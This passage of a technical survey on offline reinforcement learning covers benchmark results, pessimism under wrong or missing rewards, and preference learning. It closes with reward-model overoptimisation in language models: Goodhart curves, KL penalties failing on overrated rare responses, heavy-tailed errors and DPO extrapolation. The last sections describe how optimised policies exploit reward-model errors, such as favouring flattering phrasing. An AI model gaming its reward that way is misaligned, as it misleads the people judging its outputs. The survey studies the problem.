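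The gap between fitted Q-iteration and the protected methods is harder to interpret because protection is not the only difference between them. Rawat deliberately ran fitted Q-iteration without a target network, a slowly updated copy of the Q-network that steadies the targets, while CQL and IQL both had one, and CQL turned out to need it. Positivity also held throughout, since even 5% random pricing gives every price a probability of at least 0.5%. If poor coverage were the main cause of the failure, fitted Q-iteration should have improved at 90% random pricing, and it didn't. Missing state-price pairs may still have contributed, because 10,000 records can cover at most about 40% of the 24,800 possible pairs.

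The IQL variant also picks the highest-valued price instead of using AWR. Rawat calls the two equivalent in the limit, but that is true only when the choice is limited to recorded actions, and the variant can choose a price that is not in the log. With a spoilage cost of $10 per unit, every method fell to between 48% and 53%, so the 92% result does not hold in general.

### Benchmark scores, old and new

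For years, researchers compared these methods on D4RL, a collection of simulated robot datasets from 2020. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compiles scores that give the following averages, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The AntMaze tasks require the learner to join pieces of different recorded routes through a maze.

| Method | Locomotion, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
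|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 | 21 |
| BCQ | 65 | 24 |
| BEAR | 39 | 24 |
| Decision Transformer | 65 | 16 |
| TD3+BC | 68 | 20 |
| CQL | 67 | 36 |
| IQL | 69 | 65 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The better methods score almost the same on the locomotion tasks, but AntMaze shows the weakness of conditioning on recorded returns. If a robot took a useful route to a junction and then went the wrong way, the whole route has a return of zero.

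*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) reports current scores on D4RL and on OGBench, a newer and harder set of navigation and manipulation tasks. ReBRAC is an improved version of TD3+BC. FQL and GFP train a flexible generative model of the recorded actions and train a separate policy to stay close to it.

| Benchmark | Imitation | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | GFP | ReBRAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
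| OGBench, 50 tasks | 2.8 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 52.1 | 74.8 |
| Cube Double, within OGBench | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 28.6 | 40.1 | 8.3 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 17.2 | 57.2 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| D4RL Adroit | 16.1 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 21.4 | 33.6 |

ReBRAC-v2 still maximises value while imitating the data. Its policy is a normalizing flow, a network that can represent several separate good actions and compute the exact probability of each, so it avoids averaging left and right. The penalty for distance from recorded actions is still essential. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed it and kept only the likelihood term, the average score on six development tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4, and retuning raised it only to 18.7.

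Tarasov and Katzschmann have no firm explanation for the failure on Cube Double, where a robot arm moves two blocks. Methods that learn values with flow models do much better there. On four of the tasks, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports scores of 97, 82, 93 and 25 for its own method and 27, 1, 0 and 0 for IQL. But it reports each run's best checkpoint, whereas Tarasov and Katzschmann score the last one.

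Tuning for ReBRAC-v2 used about 600 trial configurations, followed by a search over 16 pairs of penalty weights for each environment, all scored by running policies in the simulator. Although the learning is offline, the tuning depends on this online testing, so a hospital could not copy the procedure.

### How much extrapolation to forbid

To add more caution, Zhang and colleagues recently used a lower bound on each action's value, the average of two value networks' estimates minus half their difference. During training, they shift each of the policy's actions slightly in the direction that raises this bound, so that the targets come from actions on which the networks agree. They report that this improves TD3+BC and a diffusion-policy method. The bound fails where both networks make the same error.

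Mao and colleagues argue that methods like IQL forbid too much. They allow the policy to choose actions close to recorded ones, and they let the values of those actions enter the target only in part:

r + γ[ λ · (highest Q among nearby actions) + (1 − λ) · (highest Q among recorded actions) ]

In the earlier example of a state that leads back to itself, an unseen action rated 0.1 too high inflated the recorded action's value to 9.9. With λ = 0.25, the same error inflates it to about 2.5. The learner would still choose the overrated action if it counted as nearby, so the restriction on distance has to exclude that action.

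On the older D4RL tasks, the method raised IQL's locomotion average from 69 to 79 and its AntMaze average from 65 to 73. Most of the locomotion gain came from datasets of mediocre behaviour, where there was more to improve. The experiments also support limiting extrapolation, because estimated values grew as λ rose towards 1 and in some runs diverged. Mao and colleagues prove that their policy does at least as well as the best one built from recorded actions, but the proof assumes that the network generalises correctly near the data, which is the point in dispute. That assumption may not hold when a small change in an action, such as a robot's grip or a drug's dose, matters a great deal.

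Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that the bottleneck is often policy extraction rather than value learning. Over 15,488 runs, they trained value functions once and then extracted policies from them in different ways. Gradient ascent on Q, combined with imitation of the data, matched or beat advantage-weighted regression (AWR) in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking robot with varied data from exploratory policies, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99, both using the same values learned by implicit Q-learning.

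There are three proposed explanations for the weakness of advantage-weighted regression (AWR). First, its actions stay within the range spanned by the recorded ones. Second, a few records with very large weights can dominate the fit. Third, because every weight is positive, a flexible network can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, and end up close to plain imitation.

Park and colleagues also measured how far policies' actions were from an expert's as training continued online. The error fell on states the agent visited but often stayed flat on recorded states. They conclude that the main difficulty is often acting well in new states, which fits the way small changes in action compound into large changes in state. The error on recorded states could be flat but still large, though the error on visited states was also the best predictor of returns. They recommend collecting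 data with broad coverage, even if it includes some poor actions. These findings don't justify removing constraints, since the rule they prefer still contains an imitation term, with a weight tuned separately for each setting.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* tests whether a policy can move further from the data in several short steps. It trains a chain of policies, each penalised for distance from the one before, and only the first supplies actions for the value targets. Across the strongest penalties tested, a chain of four averaged 69.1 on nine locomotion tasks, against 66.6 for TD3+BC. Across a range of weaker penalties, the chain's average rose to 79.9 while TD3+BC's fell to 41.9. But a matched control that penalised the later policies for distance from the first policy instead averaged 0.73 points higher than the chain, so the benefit may not come from the short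 steps. The chain also differs from TD3+BC in that the policy supplying the targets stays closer to the data while the final policy moves further away.

ReBRAC-v2 averages four value networks in its targets and takes their minimum only when improving the policy. Using the minimum in the targets as well cut the six-task average from 63.7 to 4.2, although other searches found good configurations that did so. Being strict about the targets and looser about the final choice may therefore not be a good general rule. The right amount of caution seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm, which may be why stricter and looser methods can both report improvements over the same baselines.

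### When imitation does as well

Plain imitation is hard to beat when the most common recorded action in each state is a good one. On D4RL's three expert locomotion datasets, imitation averages 104, IQL 105 and CQL 100 in the scores compiled by Mao and colleagues. In the pricing experiment, the favourite price for each demand level remained the most common even when 90% of the prices were random. Imitation therefore recovered that price, which was close to optimal.

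Value learning outperforms imitation when good decisions are scattered among bad ones. On the D4RL datasets that mix behaviour from different stages of training, imitation averages 28, against 71 for IQL and 72 for CQL. On OGBench, imitation scores close to zero. A physician's records may or may not contain this kind of mixture, and training an imitation policy first is a simple check. If a much more elaborate method barely improves on that policy, the extra extrapolation adds very little.

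## Offline learning from learned, missing or wrong rewards

So far, the multi-step methods have learned from correct recorded rewards. If the rewards are wrong too, their errors add to the errors in the values. In the earlier loop, a network rated an untested action 0.1 above the recorded one, which inflated the recorded action's value to 9.9. If a reward model also overrates the recorded action by 0.1 at every step, that action's value settles at 19.9 instead. Even so, badly wrong rewards often do little harm to an offline learner.

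### Zero, random and negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with their negatives, zeros, or random values between 0 and 1. They tested CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer and two methods with pessimistic guarantees, ATAC and PSPI (the practical version of Xie and colleagues' method).

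The tests covered 15 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots and 15 tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects. The team trained about 16,000 agents, including those for tuning and some safety tests. The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores, measured with the true reward on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The dataset names describe the policies that produced the data. "Replay" data come from many policies, and "medium-expert" data mix mediocre and expert behaviour.

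| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, random | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
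| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
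| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC scored higher with each wrong reward than with the true one. The robot has to move forward without falling. In the data it fell after 457 steps on average, but ATAC's policies kept it upright for at least 997 of the 1,000 possible steps under every wrong reward. On expert data, ATAC reached expert level with every reward. All five algorithms did the same on the walker2d and HalfCheetah expert data, but IQL and CQL did much worse on the hopper expert data.

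Wrong rewards lowered scores substantially on other datasets. On HalfCheetah data that did not come purely from an expert, training with wrong rewards usually scored no better than imitation, and ATAC's score fell by half on the medium-expert mixture. On the replay data for hopper and walker2d, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 18 to 54 points, though ATAC still beat imitation.

For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, the team tried four settings for each dataset and reward and reported the one with the best true score in the simulator. Someone without the true reward could not choose settings this way. When training on wrong rewards, the team also deleted the transitions in which hopper and walker2d fall, and this alone can sharply lower CQL's score. On the medium walker2d data, deleting the falls cut CQL's score from 81 to 2 even with the true rewards, the same score it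 got with zero rewards. ATAC was much less sensitive, although deleting the falls raised its true-reward score on the random hopper data from 5.6 to 18.8.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues explain the result through pessimism. A pessimistic learner has low regret under the reward function it is given, and also under other reward functions that agree with that one on the data. One of these assigns −B to every state-action pair outside the data's support.

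Suppose the recorded rewards, right or wrong, lie between −1 and 1, and some policy never leaves the support. That policy earns at least −1 per step on average. A policy that spends a fraction p of its occupancy outside the support earns at most (1 − p) − Bp. If the learned policy has negligible regret, its average can't be lower than the first policy's, so

(1 − p) − Bp ≥ −1, which gives p ≤ 2/(B + 1)

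With B = 199, at most 1% of the learned policy's occupancy lies outside the data. This bound depends only on the range of the recorded rewards, so it holds even if the rewards are entirely wrong. In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the return under the given reward while never leaving the data's support. They call this tendency to stay within the support a "survival instinct".

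It explains how a robot can stay upright when the reward penalizes it for doing so. Suppose each step upright gives a reward of −1, falling ends the episode with no further penalty, and γ = 0.99. Staying up forever is worth −100, so a learner with an accurate value for falling should fall at once. But if the data contain no falls, a pessimistic learner may value falling at −200, the lowest value that ATAC's settings allow in this case, which makes staying up the better choice.

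These policies can outperform imitation because the constraint applies to the whole future. A policy can choose a recorded action at every step and still reach states where the recordings stop. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early when the agent touched lava. Imitation failed to reach the key, while PEVI, the pessimistic value iteration described earlier, learned the same successful policy from all three wrong rewards.

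### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that stay there are good. Li and colleagues say a dataset has a positive bias if, for any wrong reward in some class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this property because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. The hopper data have it because recordings end when the robot falls. Longer recordings therefore tend to have higher returns, and a policy that can continue indefinitely within the data is usually a good one.

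HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so their length doesn't indicate how well the agent ran. The medium-expert mixture contains both mediocre and expert running, so the learner needs a correct reward to tell them apart.

For Meta-World, the team created a length bias by ending each successful recording with a marker that the learner treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. ATAC's average success rate over the 15 tasks was 73% with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones. Imitation also averaged 71%, so neither the true reward nor offline learning added much on average. Without the markers, all recordings would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

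The same reasoning suggests training a safe policy simply by deleting every dangerous transition and running an ordinary pessimistic algorithm on the rest. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated safety tasks. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised algorithm for each task did so on seven. But on one group of tasks, ATAC's costs reached almost six times the limit. The theory requires a safe policy that can stay within the remaining data, and deleting transitions doesn't ensure that one exists.

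This robustness can also preserve harmful patterns in the data. Li and colleagues warn that if a dataset reflects racial or gender bias, relabelling it with a better reward may not correct the learned policy. If physicians never offered a treatment to some group of patients, a pessimistic learner will avoid offering it to them too, however high its new reward.

### What benchmark scores measure

Comparing a method with imitation is a useful check, but a method can beat imitation without using the reward. On the medium hopper data, ATAC beat imitation by 31 points with the true reward and by 41 points with no reward information. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) independently found that replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant gave similar or better performance on many offline benchmarks.

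Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards. They estimate a dataset's positive bias as

J⋆ / (J⋆ − lowest return under the three wrong rewards)

where J⋆ is the estimated best return. With D4RL scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. An improvement on the second dataset is much better evidence that an algorithm maximises reward. The locomotion averages that papers usually report combine both kinds of dataset.

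### When broad data hurt

The usual advice is to collect varied data. Broader coverage lets a learner compete with more policies, and Park and colleagues recommended it even if it means including some poor actions. This advice assumes that the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

When ATAC was trained with the negated reward, switching from expert to medium-expert data lowered its score from 108 to 73 on walker2d and from 93 to 41 on HalfCheetah. With the true reward, the scores fell by about 4 and 3 points. Adding mediocre data brought more behaviours within the data's support, and a wrong reward could favour the worse ones.

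Broader data can raise the return of the best policy that stays within the data's support and lower the return of the worst. Suppose every such policy earns between 70 and 80. Even one trained on a reversed reward then earns at least 70. If new data widen the range to 0–100, training on the correct reward can raise the return by up to 20 points, but training on a reversed reward can lower it by up to 70. A hospital that measures outcomes well should therefore want varied records, but one with only a crude proxy for outcomes might do better with the records of its best physicians.

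### Labelling missing rewards with zero

Often some records have trustworthy rewards and many more have none. The obvious remedy is to fit a reward model to the labelled records and use it to label the rest. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests the simpler method of giving every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, which is set to zero.

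Zero-labelling gives every unlabelled record a reward of zero. If a random tenth of the records for every state-action pair have labels, zero-labelling multiplies every average reward by 0.1. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, and the learner gains many more records of how states change. But uneven labelling can reverse the ranking. Suppose drug A works 60% of the time and half its records have labels, while drug B works 50% of the time and all its records have labels. After zero-labelling, A appears to work 30% of the time and B 50%.

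Yu and colleagues tested the method on the hopping robot with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The reweighted version keeps only unlabelled transitions whose conservative value estimates are high relative to those of the labelled data. The last column shows results with the same data added with correct rewards and no reweighting.

| Labelled | Unlabelled | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | Correct labels |
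|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero labels caused the failure in the third row, since correct labels raised the score. In the second row, adding mediocre data hurt just as much with correct labels, so the zero labels were not the cause. The last row resembles Li and colleagues' zero-reward experiments on expert data, and positive data bias probably explains most of that success.

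Fitted reward models did worse than zero-labelling. On two maze tasks with 10,000 expert transitions, zero-labelling scored 82.7 and 33.1, while a learned reward model scored zero on both. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model generalised poorly from so few labels. They also point out that policy optimisation favours state-action pairs that a fitted model overrates, whereas a label of zero never overrates a pair, like the lowest possible reward assigned earlier to unsupported actions. More labels or a pessimistic reward model might change the result.

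### Preferences between recorded segments

When a dataset has no rewards, a reward can be learned from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown's method fits several reward networks to a few comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model with each segment's summed reward. It then samples random pairs of segments and picks the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. If a fraction p of the networks rank one segment higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the networks split evenly. A person compares the two chosen segments, and the process repeats. Finally, the learned reward is used to label the whole dataset, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on it.

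In one experiment, the data came from a simulated robot moving between random points in a small maze. The person comparing short segments of the data preferred counter-clockwise circuits. Offline learning joined segments together into a policy that circled the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a full circuit. Shin and colleagues found that learned rewards matter most for this kind of task, where the data are varied or come from several tasks. Li and colleagues' results suggest the same, because such data offer many ways to stay within the support.

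People can make these comparisons without running the robot, which is safer, but they cannot compare behaviour that is missing from the dataset. The reward for that behaviour is still an extrapolation, and the offline algorithm has to avoid those regions.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the reward itself pessimistic. They keep every reward function r that explains the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one, and choose

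π̂ = argmax_π min_r [ J_r(π) − J_r(reference) ]

The reference is usually the behaviour in the data. Subtracting its return is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between trajectories. For example, one remaining reward function might give the reference a return of 5 and a new policy a return of 6, while another might give them 0 and 1. The new policy's return is uncertain, but its advantage over the reference is 1 under both functions.

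The regret bound requires good data coverage only for the comparison policy. When that policy is the reference itself, the coverage term vanishes, so with high probability the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour in the data. But the bound grows quickly with the range of trajectory rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, widening the range from 2 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 250. When one trajectory is far better than another, people almost always prefer it, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference. The optimisation is also hard to solve exactly, and the paper suggests replacing the constraint on r with a penalty.

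### One label for a whole trajectory

A preference between two full courses of treatment, or a record of whether the patient recovered, doesn't show which decision mattered. Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient can be as large as the trajectory coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the comparison policy to its probability in the data. The ratios at each step multiply, as importance weights do, so this coefficient is 1,048,576 in the earlier one-state problem, while the state-action ratio is only 2.

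Zhan and colleagues also prove that state-action coverage is not enough in general, even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. A two-step example shows the difficulty. Each patient receives drug A or B at both visits, and half the records show A then B while the other half show B then A. Each drug makes up half the records at each visit, so state-action coverage is good. Every patient has a total reward of 1. The following two possibilities fit the totals exactly:

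| Possibility | A first | B first | A second | B second | A, A in total | B, B in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the good drug | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B is the good drug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Such records cannot show whether to give A twice or B twice, however many there are. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Zhan and colleagues' lower bound as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential.

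However, the physicians in this example always switched drugs, so their second choice depended on the first. If they had chosen at random at each visit, some patients would have received A twice or B twice, and the totals would have settled the question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that state-action coverage is enough when the data come from a Markov policy, whose choices depend only on the current state. The learner fits per-step rewards by least squares so that their sums match the recorded totals.

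To sketch why this works, suppose the errors in the fitted rewards sum to nearly zero on the recorded trajectories. Under a Markov policy, what follows a state doesn't depend on how the patient reached it, so the same range of futures follows every route into the state. The errors can therefore cancel only if they add up to nearly the same amount, φ(s), on every route into state s. The error at each step from s to s′ is then about φ(s′) − φ(s), and these differences telescope to nearly zero along any path made of well-covered steps, including paths that never occur as a whole in the data.

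The fitted reward may therefore credit the wrong visit without changing any covered policy's estimated return. With total rewards between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues bound the error of that estimate by

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C_π log(|R|/δ) / n )

where C_π is the largest state-action ratio at any step and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. But if the learner fixes the fitted reward and then optimises a policy on it, the guarantee requires all-policy coverage, because the optimiser may choose any candidate.

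*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives guarantees that require coverage only of the best policy. The algorithm jointly chooses a pessimistic reward and value function for each policy it considers. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories for a regret of ε, ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps per trajectory and C is the best policy's coverage coefficient. Ren and Xie prove that the dependence on H and ε is unavoidable. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is of order H³/ε², so having only one label per trajectory multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about H, or 20 for a course of 20 visits. Preferences give the same leading rate, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model. These guarantees also assume realizability and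 a form of Bellman completeness that holds for every candidate reward.

### When only complete success counts

These results rely on the outcome being a sum. Ren and Xie show that learning can become intractable if a trajectory succeeds only when every step does. Suppose physicians choose at random between two drugs at each of 20 visits, and only one of the two is correct each time. State-action coverage is excellent, with a coefficient of 2, but only about one patient in a million receives the correct drug at every visit. Nearly every record is therefore a failure, and it doesn't show which choices were wrong.

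They prove that any learner's worst-case regret is at least ¼(1 − n·2^(1−H)). With 20 visits, lowering this bound to 1/8 takes at least 262,144 trajectories, and each additional visit doubles that number. If the records instead gave the number of correct choices, 1,000 trajectories would be enough. Patients who received the correct drug at a given visit would average one more correct choice than the others, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14.

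How useful the labels are depends on the behaviour policy as well as the outcome rule. If the physicians chose correctly 95% of the time at each visit, about 36% of patients would succeed, and the failures would cluster among those who received an incorrect drug. The lower bound applies to the worst case, in which success is too rare for the labels to be useful.

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify a tractable class of outcome rules. One measures how much differences in per-step rewards shrink when the rule combines them into an outcome, and the other how much they shrink in the one-step targets used to learn values. Under some regularity conditions, if neither coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially. The learner must know the rule in advance, which is reasonable for a task with defined stages but less so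 for a patient's overall recovery.

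## Reward models for language models

Training a language model on human preferences usually follows the InstructGPT pattern described earlier, which is offline learning with a single step. People compare responses sampled from a reference model π_ref, and a reward model r̂ fitted to their choices scores new responses. The language model then trains on an objective that Liu and colleagues give in this form:

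maximise E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The one-step regret decomposition applies, so the main danger comes from responses whose reward r̂ overestimates.

Positivity formally holds because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so π_ref gives every possible response a probability above zero. Coverage is still very poor. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and a policy that always gave it would have a coverage coefficient of 2²⁰⁰. Nearly every response that the reward model scores during policy training is therefore missing from the data used to train the reward model.

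### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, whose judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

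They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves, with constants a and b that differ between reward models and methods:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

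Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, between the same two points. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

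Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

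The fall in true reward requires an error other than random noise in the reward model, such as a feature that predicts quality among ordinary responses but not among extreme ones. If r̂ were the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward would keep rising, on average by half as much as the predicted reward.

These experiments used models that are now old, and Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They consider responses whose true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. The comparisons say nothing about a response that appears in none of them, so M comparisons can inform a choice among at most 2M responses. The bound behind the optimizer's curse then limits the gain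 over the reference model. A KL budget of K sets a separate limit, and together they give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come within a constant factor of this bound when preferences are noiseless. With noisy preferences, the factor also depends on the amount of noise.

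The test of the formula used 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, sampled from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The square-root-of-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. It implies that ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only about 2.3, and that doubling the gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power. The theory leaves out generalisation between similar responses, which real reward models depend on, so the close fit is somewhat surprising.

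The rise and fall also appears in recent best-of-n experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. When one standard reward model was used to choose the answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per question. On the hard reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

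### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose the reference model gives some response with probability p = 0.000001. The reward model scores it 1, although its true reward is 0, and correctly scores every other response 0. Let β be 0.05.

To find the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, we set its derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives

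π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r̂(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The overrated response has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, and all the others together have a weight of about 1. The policy therefore gives the overrated response 485/486 of its probability, or 99.8%. The penalty fails because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Always giving this response costs 0.05 × log(10⁶) = 0.69, which is less than the predicted gain of 1.

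The chi-squared divergence is half the mean squared deviation of the ratio from 1:

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_π_ref[ ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )² ]

Let q be the new probability of the overrated response. The other responses all have the same score, so they keep their relative proportions, and the objective becomes

q − (β/2) · (q − p)² / ( p(1 − p) )

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p + p(1 − p)/β, which is about 21p, or 0.002%. Always giving the response would now incur a penalty of about 25,000.

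In this example, the true return is 0 under either penalty, although the KL-optimal policy has a predicted return of 0.998. If the response's true reward were −10, the true return would be almost −10 for the KL-optimal policy and about −0.0002 for the chi-squared-optimal policy.

Doubling β to 0.1 would reduce the response's share under the KL penalty to 2.2%, so a careful choice of β can prevent this failure. But the right β depends on how rare the overrated responses are. At β = 0.05, an error of 1 gives the affected responses most of the policy's probability if their total original probability is above e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Single long responses are usually far rarer than that, so the danger comes from whole types of response, such as every answer that uses some flattering phrase. The chi-squared penalty has a drawback too, because a rare response that really is excellent also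 gets only 21 times its original probability.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail more completely when the reward error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that, under the reference model, r̂ exceeds x with probability x⁻³, and that the high scores are all errors. A score above 10,000 then has probability 10⁻¹². A policy that gives a response with such a score to one prompt in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If it instead gives a response scoring above a million to one prompt in 10,000, the average rises by about 100 and the divergence falls to 0.003.

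The predicted reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. True quality hardly changes, because the policy answers nearly every prompt as before. With Gaussian errors, the same two policies would gain only about 0.007 and 0.0009 standard deviations. A chi-squared penalty prevents this growth if the scores have finite variance σ², because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average score to σ√(2D_χ²).

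Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails that looked light. They also proved that with light-tailed error, the optimal policies can reach arbitrarily high true utility as the KL penalty weakens. Their warning is therefore mainly about future sources of reward. But light tails don't make a given β safe. The KL penalty fails in the one-in-a-million example even though the error there is never larger than 1.

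### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the KL-optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The policy then has an implicit reward for every possible response, including those that nobody compared.

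*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this reward can extrapolate badly. Suppose one prompt has four possible responses. The reference model gives a standard answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two unusual answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1 in 2,000 each. The rest of the time, it gives a fourth answer, worth 0. The learner knows all of this except which unusual answer is worth 1.

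With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears, in which case both possibilities fit the data equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one and β is 0.05, DPO gives the worthless unusual answer about 96% of the probability. The standard answer falls from 50% to about 4%, even though it is better than the only other answer in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data.

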